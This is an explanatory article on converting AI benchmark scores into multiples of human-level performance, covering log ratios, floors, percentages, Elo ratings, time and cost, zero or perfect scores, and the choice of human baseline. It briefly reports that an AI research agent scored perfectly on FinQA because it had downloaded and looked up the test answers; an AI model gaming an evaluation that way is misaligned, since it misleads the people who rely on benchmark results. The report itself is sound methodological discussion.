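# Measuring AI performance as a multiple of human level, and combining the results across benchmarks

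## Benchmarks, human baselines and logarithmic scales

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and follow their progress. Some benchmarks include a human result on the same tasks, and analysts often express AI performance as a multiple of that result. If a person needs 60 minutes for a task and an AI system does the same work in 6, the system is ten times as fast. Because this ratio has no unit, analysts can compare results from very different tests. Many combine them into a single figure, such as an average multiple of human level or the share of tests on which AI has overtaken people. That figure depends on which people were tested, what the original scores measured and how the results were combined.

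### Raw scores and their units

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a level "bench" for the surveyor's rod and served as the reference point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). By their definition, an AI benchmark has several parts. The task is a specified problem, such as transcribing speech. The test dataset contains examples of the task, typically inputs with the desired outputs, and is separate from the data developers use to train the system. The metric is the rule that turns the system's outputs into a measure of success, usually a single number. That number, before any conversion, is the raw score.

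The unit of a raw score depends on the task. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) build six components used to make new AI systems. The score for one task is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Another is the simulated income, in dollars, that a system for running a large model earns per hour of processor time. The other four scores are fractions, such as the share of software problems that a newly trained model resolves.

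Averaging the six numbers despite their different units gives 2.62 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.61 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both run inside the coding program Claude Code. DeepSeek's model seems to win, mainly because its perplexity is worse, at 20.67 against 12.89. Writing the income in cents instead of dollars changes the averages to 26.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reverses the order even though the agents' work is the same.

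Scores that share a unit can also mislead. Question sets are usually scored by per cent correct, but a given percentage is harder to reach on some sets than on others. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 70 per cent for experts in the relevant field on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a human figure of 92 per cent on GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants. An AI system that scored 80 per cent on both would be above the expert average on GPQA Diamond but below the human figure on GAIA.

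### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a task under specified conditions. Human level on that task is performance equal to the baseline. The definition includes the group and the conditions because changing either can change the score.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build AI agents for a simulated business user, specifies the conditions of its human baseline. Two people, neither an author of the task, solved each task independently. They had a soft limit of four hours, and their work was scored by the same procedure as the AI system's. They could use an AI coding assistant, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Human level on this benchmark therefore means the performance of a person with AI help, which is a higher standard than the same person working alone if the assistant is useful.

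A baseline can also be a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports how long software tasks took skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. The researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, but 21 of the 169 tasks had no human attempt, so they estimated those times themselves. Human baselines are rare in benchmarks for AI agents, according to *AppSci-Bench*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists what a reader needs to judge a baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any difference between their test and the AI system's.

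Some papers also use "human baseline" more loosely. In *Singularity-Bench* it means software built by teams of engineers, such as SGLang, a widely used program for running large models. Matching SGLang is different from matching one engineer who has the same 12 hours as the agent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* assumes rather than measures a baseline of 100 per cent for two sets of tasks, office work and household chores, because people routinely do such tasks.

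### The log multiple

The multiple of human level, r, is AI performance divided by the human baseline. When lower is better, as with time, the ratio is inverted so that a higher r always means better performance. If a human takes 60 minutes and the AI takes 6, r = 60/6 = 10. The log multiple is the base-10 logarithm of r, which is +1 in this example because 10 = 10^1. Scores with a floor or ceiling need further rules.

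| AI system's time on the 60-minute task | Multiple of human level (r) | Log multiple | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | −1 | a tenth of human level |
| 120 minutes | 0.5 | −0.30 | half of human level |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 0 | parity |
| 30 minutes | 2 | +0.30 | twice human level |
| 6 minutes | 10 | +1 | ten times human level |
| 36 seconds | 100 | +2 | a hundred times human level |

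Raising 10 to the power of the log multiple gives r, so a log multiple of +0.5 is about 3.2 times human level, not 5.

The reason for taking logarithms is that plain ratios are lopsided. Every result worse than human level lies between 0 and 1, while results better than human level run from 1 upwards without limit. Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when they combine clinical trials, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, illustrate it with a halving and a doubling. These are opposites and ought to average to no effect, yet the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Their logarithms are equal and opposite, and average to 0. An AI system that is twice as fast as people at one task and half as fast at another would thus come out 25 per cent better than human on a plain average of ratios, and exactly at parity on an average of log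 multiples. (Which average suits which purpose is a separate question.)

Percentage differences also depend on which value is the base. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, compare two goods priced at 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second costs 25 per cent more than the first, but the first costs only 20 per cent less than the second. Successive percentage changes do not add up either, since two rises of 5 per cent make a total rise of 10.25 per cent.

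They then work out which measures avoid both faults. A measure of the relative difference between x and y should stay the same when both are converted from, say, centimetres to inches, so it must be a function H(y/x) of their ratio. For successive changes by factors p and q to add up, H must also satisfy H(pq) = H(p) + H(q). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, H(p) = c × log p, where c sets the size of the unit. Decibels, the unit of relative loudness, and base-10 logarithms use different values of c, with a log multiple of +1 equal to 10 decibels. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces the use of the logarithm of a ratio as a measure of change to an 1879 paper by McAlister.

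For AI results, additivity means that equal distances on the log scale represent equal factors of improvement. Suppose three successive systems reach 0.1, 0.5 and 2 times human level on some task. The first improvement is a factor of 5, or +0.70 on the log scale, and the second is a factor of 4, or +0.60. These add up to +1.30, the logarithm of 20, which is the total factor of improvement from 0.1 to 2. On a plain scale, the two improvements are 0.4 and 1.5, so the second looks almost four times as large as the first even though it is the smaller factor.

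The log scale also fits extreme results on one chart. On a 10-centimetre linear axis from 0 to 100, a system at a tenth of human level and one at parity are less than a millimetre apart. On a log axis from −1 to +2, they are a third of the axis apart, the same distance as between 10 and 100 times human level.

A score of zero can't be placed on this scale, because the logarithm falls without limit as r approaches 0. Such scores are common enough to matter. In *Singularity-Bench*, six of the 11 agents scored zero on the income task because they produced no working system, and an analyst using log multiples would need a rule for handling those scores.

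### Which scores allow ratios

Dividing one score by another makes sense only on some kinds of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without spoiling their use.

An ordinal scale, such as a ranking, records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If three AI systems come first, second and third, the gap between the first two may be tiny and the next gap huge, and any other numbers in the same order would work just as well. Strictly speaking, ordinal data can be summarized with a median but not a mean, because averaging treats the gaps between ranks as equal.

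On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal differences but the zero is set by convention, so means and differences are meaningful but ratios are not. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is the usual example. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

A ratio scale, such as duration, has a true zero. Sixty minutes is ten times 6 minutes, and the ratio is the same in seconds, 3,600 to 360. Multiplying all the values by a constant is allowed, since it only changes the unit, but adding a constant is not. Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales, so taking the logarithm of a multiple of human level also requires a ratio scale.

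Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the ratings of chatbots on a public site where people vote between two answers. In March 2026 the best model with downloadable weights had 1,454 points and the best closed model had 1,503, a lead of 49 points, which the report also gives as 3.4 per cent. As with chess ratings, only the differences between these ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction of which model beats which, but it would shrink the lead to 2.0 per cent. The 49-point lead is therefore meaningful, but the percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of where the scale starts.

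Ratios of time, money and solved tasks are meaningful. A system that solves 40 tasks solves twice as many as one that solves 20, but it is not necessarily twice as skilled. The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that most benchmarks are a "grab-bag" of tasks, and that the designer's choice of tasks and weights stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

### From raw results to a headline number

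Turning a set of raw scores into a single figure requires deciding what to measure, whom to compare with, how to transform the scores, how to combine them, and which benchmarks to include. *Singularity-Bench* is a compact example that involves all five decisions. The table converts the scores of its best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

| Task | Raw score | Human baseline | Claude Opus 5.5 | r | Log multiple |
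|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model from scratch | perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 | +0.045 |
| Further training on chosen texts | accuracy | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 | +0.261 |
| Training by trial and error to write code | share of problems resolved | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 | −0.005 |
| Running a large model for users | dollars per GPU-hour | 8.18 | 11.52 | 1.41 | +0.149 |
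| Building a coding assistant around a model | mean task score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 | +0.029 |
| Managing many models on a cluster | timeliness and completion | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 | +0.045 |

Zhou and colleagues average the six values of r and report 1.25, or 25 per cent above the human baselines.

The index measures the quality of the finished system after a fixed working time. The cost of the AI service is listed separately. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in the Codex program, reached an index of 0.70 for $4.36, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $425. The cheaper agent would be far ahead on an index of results per dollar.

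The choice of baseline matters just as much. For the second task, the baseline is a published recipe for mixing training texts, which reached an accuracy of 0.175. The researchers also ran a naive mixture with equal shares from every source, which reached 0.117. Using that as the baseline would raise the task's r from 1.82 to 2.73 and the index from 1.25 to 1.40. The date when "AI reached human level" likewise depends on which people it is compared with. According to the forum post *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, leading AI systems passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and subject experts in 2025, all on technical and scientific benchmarks.

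The ratio is one of several ways to compare a model's score with the human baseline. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in the *AI Index Report 2026* scored 50.1 per cent and people scored 90.1. Stanford HAI charts results as a percentage of the human baseline, which would put this model at 56 per cent. The model's log multiple is −0.25. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result at −100. If the first system on ClockBench had scored 10.1 per cent, the model would be at −50, because half of the original gap would remain. Both scales put parity at 0, but below 0 the log multiple depends on the ratio of the two scores, while the Our World in Data scale shows how much of the original gap remains.

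Other researchers replace the ratio of scores with measures based on shares of a population. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose to test a large sample of adults on the same tasks and report the percentage whom the AI system outperforms. Romero and colleagues grade each question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, on a logarithmic scale. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer has level 3. Both proposals need far more human data than a single baseline score, and Romero and colleagues rely on a language model to estimate how untested populations would answer.

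The combined result depends on the type of average. The plain average of the six multiples in the table is 1.25, while averaging their logs and converting back gives 1.22. The choice of benchmarks matters more here, because without the second task, where Claude Opus 5.5 did best, the plain average falls to 1.14. Stanford HAI's chart of AI against human performance covers 11 benchmarks, including image classification, reading comprehension and competition mathematics, all of which allow structured scoring. The chart omits household robotics, although the same report puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12 per cent.

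## Turning a raw score into a multiple of human level

Depending on what the score measures, an analyst may have to do the following before taking the logarithm: subtract a floor, divide by the human baseline, and invert the ratio if lower scores are better. For some scores, especially percentages, several calculations are defensible and give very different multiples. In the formulas below, A is the AI system's score, H is the human baseline and F is the floor.

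| Kind of score | Formula for r | Example | r | Log multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, more is better | A / H | AI solves 40 tasks, human 20 | 2 | +0.30 |
| Time, cost or errors, less is better | H / A | AI takes 6 minutes, human 60 | 10 | +1 |
| Score with a floor | (A − F) / (H − F) | AI 40, human 70, floor 25 | 0.33 | −0.48 |
| Per cent correct, by successes | A / H | AI 99%, human 90% | 1.1 | +0.04 |
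| Per cent correct, by errors | (100 − H) / (100 − A) | AI 99%, human 90% | 10 | +1 |
| Per cent correct, by odds | [A / (100 − A)] / [H / (100 − H)] | AI 99%, human 90% | 11 | +1.04 |
| Elo rating | 10^((A − H) / 400) | AI 400 points ahead | 10 | +1 |

### The plain ratio and its inversion

If a quantity has a true zero and no ceiling, the ratio A/H is enough. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026), which compares ways of running AI-driven searches on a limited budget, uses this ratio for benchmarks with a fixed reference value. A ratio of 1 means the score matches the reference, whatever unit the benchmark uses.

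When a lower score is better, the ratio becomes H/A. Researchers often give a percentage improvement instead. The AI research agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) predicted the free energy of molecules with an average error of 5.55 millielectronvolts, against 7.53 for the best published result. The paper lists this reduction in error as a 26 per cent improvement, whereas H/A is 7.53/5.55, or 1.36.

The difference between the two figures grows as improvements get larger. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) improve seven small machine-learning models on a single graphics card, with 40 to 120 minutes for each. Five of the tasks use scores such as accuracy, where higher is better, and two use error measures, where lower is better. The baseline B on each task is a simple training script they supplied, so the results are relative to a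 program, not a person. For an agent's score S, they compute (S − B)/B on the first five tasks and (B − S)/B on the other two, then average the seven values.

An agent that multiplies a score by ten gets (10B − B)/B = 9 for that task. An agent that cuts an error to a tenth gets (B − 0.1B)/B = 0.9. Both improvements are tenfold, and both have a log multiple of +1. An error measure can never add more than 1 to the sum, even if the agent eliminates the error. The imbalance reverses for results worse than the baseline, where a score that falls to a tenth subtracts 0.9 and an error that grows tenfold subtracts 9.

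The choice of formula affects the order of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an aggregate of +0.293 and GPT-5.5 has +0.287. If the two error measures were scored as B/S − 1, to make them comparable with the other five, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.323 to 0.320. GPT-5.5 gains more from the change because it did better on the language-modelling task, where its improvement counts as 0.39 under the original formula and 0.64 under B/S − 1. Both margins are small compared with the variation between runs of the same agent, so neither order is reliable.

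That task has another complication, which is that its unit, bits per byte, is already a logarithm. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text with the model's help, and 2 raised to that number is the model's perplexity per byte. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the baseline's 3.438 bits to 2.086, an inverted ratio of 1.65. In perplexity, the same change is from 10.84 to 4.25, a ratio of 2.55. One reason to prefer bits here is that a perfect predictor would need zero bits but would have a perplexity of 1. Either way, the analyst has to state the unit and use it for every system.

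### Subtracting a floor

On many tests, a system with no relevant ability still scores above zero. Random guessing gets 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and random button presses earn points in some video games. The human-normalised score takes that amount away from both sides of the ratio:

(A − F) / (H − F)

A value of 0 means the system does no better than the floor, and 1 means human level. Subtracting the floor can be justified if scores are on what Stevens called an interval scale, where ratios of differences are meaningful. For example, the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). Choosing a floor gives the scale a zero, and the multiple is then the system's distance above the floor divided by the human's.

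The multiple therefore depends on the floor. Suppose people average 70 per cent on a four-option test. The table shows two AI systems, which score 40 and 85 per cent, with three possible floors.

| Floor | AI at 40%: r | Log multiple | AI at 85%: r | Log multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | −0.24 | 1.21 | +0.08 |
| 25 (random guessing) | 0.33 | −0.48 | 1.33 | +0.12 |
| 35 (a simple older program) | 0.14 | −0.85 | 1.43 | +0.15 |

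The weaker system is at more than half of human level or at a seventh of it, depending on the floor. Raising the floor lowers multiples below 1 and raises multiples above 1. It never moves a system from one side of human level to the other, because A − F is larger than H − F exactly when A is larger than H. The choice of floor therefore doesn't change the number of tasks on which a system is above human level, as long as the floor is below the human baseline.

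Subtracting the floor (the random-play score) changes the multiple most for systems that score close to it. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots, lists a random-play score and a target score for each of 14 HumanoidBench tasks. The benchmark's designers set the target as a threshold for success, so a ratio of 1 means success at the task, not human level. In the maze task, random movement earns about 106 points and the target is 1,200. TD-MPC2, one of the methods compared, scored 142. Its ratio to the target is 0.12 before subtracting the floor and 0.033 after, or −0.93 and −1.48 on the log scale.

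Random scores on the 14 tasks range from −50 to 279, so each task needs its own random score subtracted. For a second benchmark, DMControl, whose scores run from 0 to 1,000, the same paper only divides by 1,000, since subtracting a random score is not part of that benchmark's usual protocol. An average over both benchmarks would mix scores where zero means random performance with scores where zero means a raw score of zero.

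The formula works for error counts without inversion, because both differences change sign. Suppose random play produces 60 errors, a person makes 20 and the AI system makes 10. The human-normalised score is (10 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 1.25, while the plain inverted ratio is 20/10 = 2. The human-normalised score also has a maximum, which in this example is 1.5, for a system that makes no errors.

A floor very close to the human baseline is also a problem, because it turns small differences in raw score into large differences in human-normalised score. With a floor of 80, a human at 81 and an AI system at 86, the human-normalised score is 6, although the plain ratio is only 1.06. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, gives 0 for the result before the agent changes anything and 1 for a reference result from the program's code repository.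 On some tasks the gap between these two results is small. To keep those tasks from dominating the average, *AgentHPOBench* limits each task's score to between −1 and 1. As a result, an agent that just reaches the reference result and one that far exceeds it both get 1.

### Percentages

Percentages of correct answers have a ceiling as well as a floor. Near the ceiling, the choice of ratio matters more than anything else, for example when a person answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and an AI system answers 99 per cent.

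- By successes, r = 99/90 = 1.1.
- By errors, r = 10/1 = 10, because the person gets ten in a hundred wrong and the AI system gets one wrong.
- By odds, r = (99/1)/(90/10) = 99/9 = 11. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one.

The odds ratio is always the product of the ratio of success rates and the ratio of error rates (1.1 × 10 = 11), so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms (0.04 + 1 = 1.04). Someone who needs finished documents and can throw away the bad ones gains little from the AI system, which produces 99 usable documents out of 100 instead of 90. Someone who has to find and repair every mistake has a tenth of the work. The first person could reasonably describe the two scores as about the same, and the second could reasonably describe the AI system's score as ten times better.

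The multiple also depends on how it is calculated when AI scores below human level. On PaperArena, a test of scientific research tasks, Stanford HAI reports a score of 38.8 per cent for the best AI agent and 83.5 per cent for experts with PhDs, and describes the agent's score as roughly half the experts'. The ratio of their success rates is 0.46. The agent fails on 61.2 per cent of the tasks and the experts on 16.5 per cent, so the multiple based on errors is 0.27. The ratio of their odds of success is 0.13, or about an eighth of human level.

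Medicine has argued about this choice for decades. Huitfeldt's *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) credits the Canadian biostatistician of that name with a solution, which she published in 1958 as "Shall we count the living or the dead?". Doctors often describe a treatment by its relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it. This ratio changes if they count survivors instead of deaths. A ratio of probabilities can also produce impossible predictions. If an AI system's success rate were always 1.2 times the human rate, it would have to score 108 per cent where people score 90.

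Sheps proposed choosing which outcome to count based on the direction of the effect. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows her title, supports this with a causal model. If certain biological assumptions hold, the ratio of bad outcomes stays the same across groups of patients when a treatment lowers the risk, and the ratio of survivors stays the same when a treatment raises it. Applied to benchmarks, the rule would count errors where the AI system is better than people and successes where it is worse.

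That rule works badly on a log scale. An AI system scoring 99 per cent against a person's 90 would get +1, but with the scores swapped it would get log(90/99), or −0.04, even though the difference in errors is tenfold in both cases. The odds ratio gives 11 and 1/11, or +1.04 and −1.04 on the log scale. This symmetry is the best argument for using it when a collection includes results both above and below human level.

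The odds ratio also stays close to whichever of the other two ratios is further from 1. If a person solves 1 per cent of some very hard problems and the AI system solves 2 per cent, the success ratio is 2, the error ratio is 1.01 and the odds ratio is 2.02. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which is about predicting a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, rescales a score s in several ways, including the logarithm of the odds, log(s/(100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and near 100 equally. In base 10, it puts 50 per cent at 0, 90 per cent at 0.95 and 99 per cent at 2.00. The log multiple by odds is the difference between two such values.

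However, error ratios and odds ratios are unstable near a perfect score. If humans score 90 per cent on a test of 100 questions and a system scores 99 per cent, one more wrong answer from the system halves the error ratio, from 10 to 5, while the success ratio barely moves, from 1.10 to 1.09. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, because they limit the score of even a perfect system. An error ratio of 10 or more therefore needs a long test with an accurate answer key.

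### Ratings and win rates

Chess federations and chatbot leaderboards use Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings converts into a ratio. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has expected odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. The base-10 log multiple is D/400.

In March 2026, the best closed chatbot led the best downloadable one by 49 points, which converts to a multiple of 10^(49/400) = 1.33. In direct comparisons, voters should prefer the closed model 57 per cent of the time. This multiple compares two AI systems. A multiple of human level requires people to be on the same rating list, as they can be in chess.

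In some benchmarks, judges choose between an AI system's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. The AI system's win rate converts in the same way. A rate of 50 per cent is parity, and a rate of 75 per cent gives odds of 3 to 1, a log multiple of +0.48 and an Elo lead of 191 points. Inferring skill from these odds is much less certain than calculating them.

### Time and cost

For time and money, the inverted ratio H/A applies directly, provided that the human and the AI deliver work of the same quality. One way to enforce this is to score incorrect work as zero, however fast it is, as KernelBench does. On this benchmark, AI systems rewrite small programs to run faster on graphics cards, and a program with correct output scores the original running time divided by the new one (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *JANUS*).

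The ratio also depends on the level of quality at which it is measured. Liu and colleagues compare their research agent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by counting how many experiments each needs to reach a given result. On a task of training a small language model, Codex needed 7.5 times as many experiments on average over all the levels that both reached, and 43 times as many at the level most favourable to the new agent. The same two runs can therefore support a claim that the new agent is 7.5 times as fast or 43 times as fast.

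When AI systems and people do the same work and an evaluator records everything, one test yields several multiples. Mercor, which sells such evaluations, published one for accounting in October 2026. According to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They worked without AI on four scenarios from closing a company's monthly accounts, searching its files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts at the same scenarios.

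| Measure | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 | r | Log multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by successes | about 37% | 100% | 2.7 | +0.43 |
| Accuracy, by errors or odds | about 37% | 100% | no finite value | none |
| Speed | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes | above 3 to above 18 | above +0.48 to above +1.26 |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 | 49 | +1.69 |

The speed range comes from comparing the ten-minute limit with the times of the fastest and slowest typical human attempts. The cost figure for the accountants assumes they earn the median US wage for their profession.

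The cost multiple of 49 already includes accuracy. Mercor graded the work against a list of criteria and divided the cost by the number of criteria met, so an accountant's mistakes raise the accountant's cost per criterion. If 37 per cent is the share of criteria that the accountants met, their accuracy accounts for a factor of 2.7 in the cost multiple, and the difference in the cost of an attempt accounts for the remaining factor of about 18. Multiplying 49 by 2.7 to get a combined advantage would count accuracy twice.

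The human score was low partly because of the test's design. Mercor's experts originally wrote the tasks to defeat AI models, with hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin a result. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. The experts expected a junior accountant to score 30 per cent and a mid-career accountant 55 per cent. Barton does not think the results mean accountants can be replaced, because the test left out work such as talking to clients.

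The scenarios were simplified versions of tasks from a larger benchmark, APEX-Accounting, where AI systems do far worse. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the best of nine leading models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the criteria, and 58 per cent of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. Mercor describes this as just over half of the work that a professional would complete, which is a multiple of 0.56 if the human baseline is assumed to be 100 per cent. The company's figures give a multiple of 2.7 on the simplified tasks, where human performance was measured.

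### Scores with no logarithm

Zeros, negative scores and perfect scores all break the conversion. GPT-4o scored close to 0 per cent on the accounting scenarios, and in the software tests above, a program that fails gets zero by rule. A score becomes negative when a system does worse than the floor, for example when an agent's changes make a program worse. Some raw scores are already negative, such as the −50 for random movement in one of the humanoid tasks, and subtracting the floor fixes these.

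When an AI system scores a true zero, the analyst can replace it with the lowest score above zero that the test allows and label the result "at most". Suppose people get 37 of 100 questions right and the AI system gets none. One correct answer would give a multiple of 1/37 and a log multiple of −1.57, so the analyst can enter that value. This is better than setting r to an arbitrary small floor. A floor of 0.01 gives a log multiple of −2 and a floor of 0.001 gives −3, there is no empirical basis for choosing between them, and an average over many benchmarks can depend heavily on the choice.

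Adding a constant to both scores also works. Adding half a question to each, a common correction in statistics, gives a ratio of 0.5/37.5 and a log multiple of −1.88. Adding a whole question gives 1/38, or −1.58. Parity stays at 0, but all other results shift slightly towards it. With a whole question added, a system with 10 correct answers moves from −0.57 to −0.54. Adding the constant to r itself, as in log(r + 0.1), is worse because it moves parity to +0.04.

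A perfect score makes the error ratio and the odds ratio infinite, so the analyst can set a cap, like the floor value at the bottom of the scale. The cap has the same weakness as the floor value, because the choice of cap determines the result. The analyst can again base the limit on the number of questions instead. If a system makes no errors on 300 independent questions, its true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of questions for 95 per cent confidence. If people get 10 per cent wrong, the analyst can then report a multiple of at least 10 by errors.

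Perfect scores are worth checking before conversion. The agent in *AIRA_2* scored 1.0 on FinQA, a set of questions about financial documents and one of the 20 machine-learning problems in *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026). The best published result was 0.78, so the multiple is 1.28 when computed from success rates and infinite when computed from error rates. An audit of the code found that the agent had downloaded the test answers and looked them up.

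The remaining option is to leave such results off the log scale and report them separately. For the income task in *Singularity-Bench*, where six of 11 agents produced no working system, an analyst could give the number of failures alongside the log multiples of the other five. This keeps invented numbers out of the data, but the average then covers only the agents that succeeded. It therefore overstates the performance of the whole group, and a reader who sees only the average will not know that.

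### A bounded alternative

Some benchmark designers avoid unlimited ratios by mapping every result onto a scale from 0 to 1. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 140 tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system. Each task comes with at least three methods designed by people, which the benchmark runs under the same conditions. The worst of these methods gets 0 and the best gets 0.5, so a score above 0.5 beats the best human-designed method. The baseline is a published method rather than a person's performance in a live test.

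If the measure has an upper limit, the formula first works out how much of the distance from the worst method to the limit the agent has covered. It then raises that fraction to a power γ, which makes the best method come out at exactly 0.5:

score = [(x − worst) / (limit − worst)]^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log[(best − worst) / (limit − worst)]

Suppose the worst method is 60 per cent accurate, the best is 90 per cent accurate and the limit is 100. The best method has covered 0.75 of the distance from the worst method to the limit, so γ = log 0.5 / log 0.75 = 2.41. An agent at 95 per cent has covered 0.875, which gives a score of 0.875^2.41 = 0.72. At 99 per cent the score is 0.94.

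For measures with no limit, such as speed, Lyu and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. Their formula simplifies to (3^t − 1)/(3^t + 1), where t is the agent's distance above the worst method divided by the best method's distance above the worst. This makes t a human-normalised score with the worst method as its floor. An agent that matches the best method has t = 1 and scores 0.5.

| t | MLS-Bench score |
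|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.99997 |
| 100 | 1.00000 |

The scale handles zeros without special rules, and no single task can dominate an average. Liu and colleagues use the same formulas but set any result worse than the worst method to 0. The scale is nearly useless for large multiples, because the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of ten but look the same, whereas on a log scale they are +1 and +2.

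The average of a bounded score can fall below the human-level midpoint even when an agent wins most tasks. On a 30-task subset of the benchmark, with scores multiplied by 100 so that 50 matches the best human-designed methods, the best version of Liu and colleagues' agent averaged 49.8 but beat all of those methods on 63 per cent of the tasks. Each task's score is a geometric mean over several settings, so a failure in one setting can bring the whole task to zero, while a narrow win scores only a few points above 50.

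## Whose performance counts as human level

Every formula for r needs a human score H, and most benchmarks have more than one. ARC-AGI-1 has at least four. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *H-ARC* (2024), crowd workers had three tries at each evaluation puzzle and solved 64.2 per cent on average, but 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on a separate private set, and that together they solved every puzzle in it.

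### Candidates for the baseline

| Baseline | What H measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | average of people recruited online | 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Trained person | average after practice or screening | 80% on a test of word meanings |
| Expert | average of people who work in the field | about 70% on GPQA Diamond |
| Best ever | champion or record holder | a chess rating of about 2800 |
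| Majority vote | the answer that most of a group gives | 93.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another |
| Panel | tasks that at least one or two members solve | 98.8% on ARC-AGI-1 |

The last two rows describe groups, and a group usually scores higher than its typical member. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. An AI system that scores 90 per cent does better than any of the five but worse than their majority vote. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain from voting is usually smaller.

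The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to replace crowd workers needs the crowd workers' score, and someone asking whether any human can still do better needs the human record. Sometimes only one of these baselines is available. Poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, as the forum essay *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, so it is hard to say when they overtook an average player.

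### What a change of baseline does

Suppose an analyst replaces the baseline H₁ with H₂. The new log multiple is

log(A / H₂) = log(A / H₁) + log(H₁ / H₂)

The last term doesn't contain A, so every system's log multiple on that task moves by the same amount and the differences between systems don't change. The sign of a system's log multiple can change, however.

OpenAI's o3 model is an example. In December 2024 it took ARC-AGI-1 in two settings, a cheap one with 6 samples per puzzle and an expensive one with 1,024. The table uses its results on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the benchmark.)

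| o3 setting | Score | Log multiple, average crowd worker (64.2%) | Log multiple, panel of crowd workers (98.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 samples | 82.8% | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| 1,024 samples | 91.5% | +0.15 | −0.03 |

Both settings are above human level in one column and below it in the other. The shift is log(64.2/98.8), or −0.19, in both rows.

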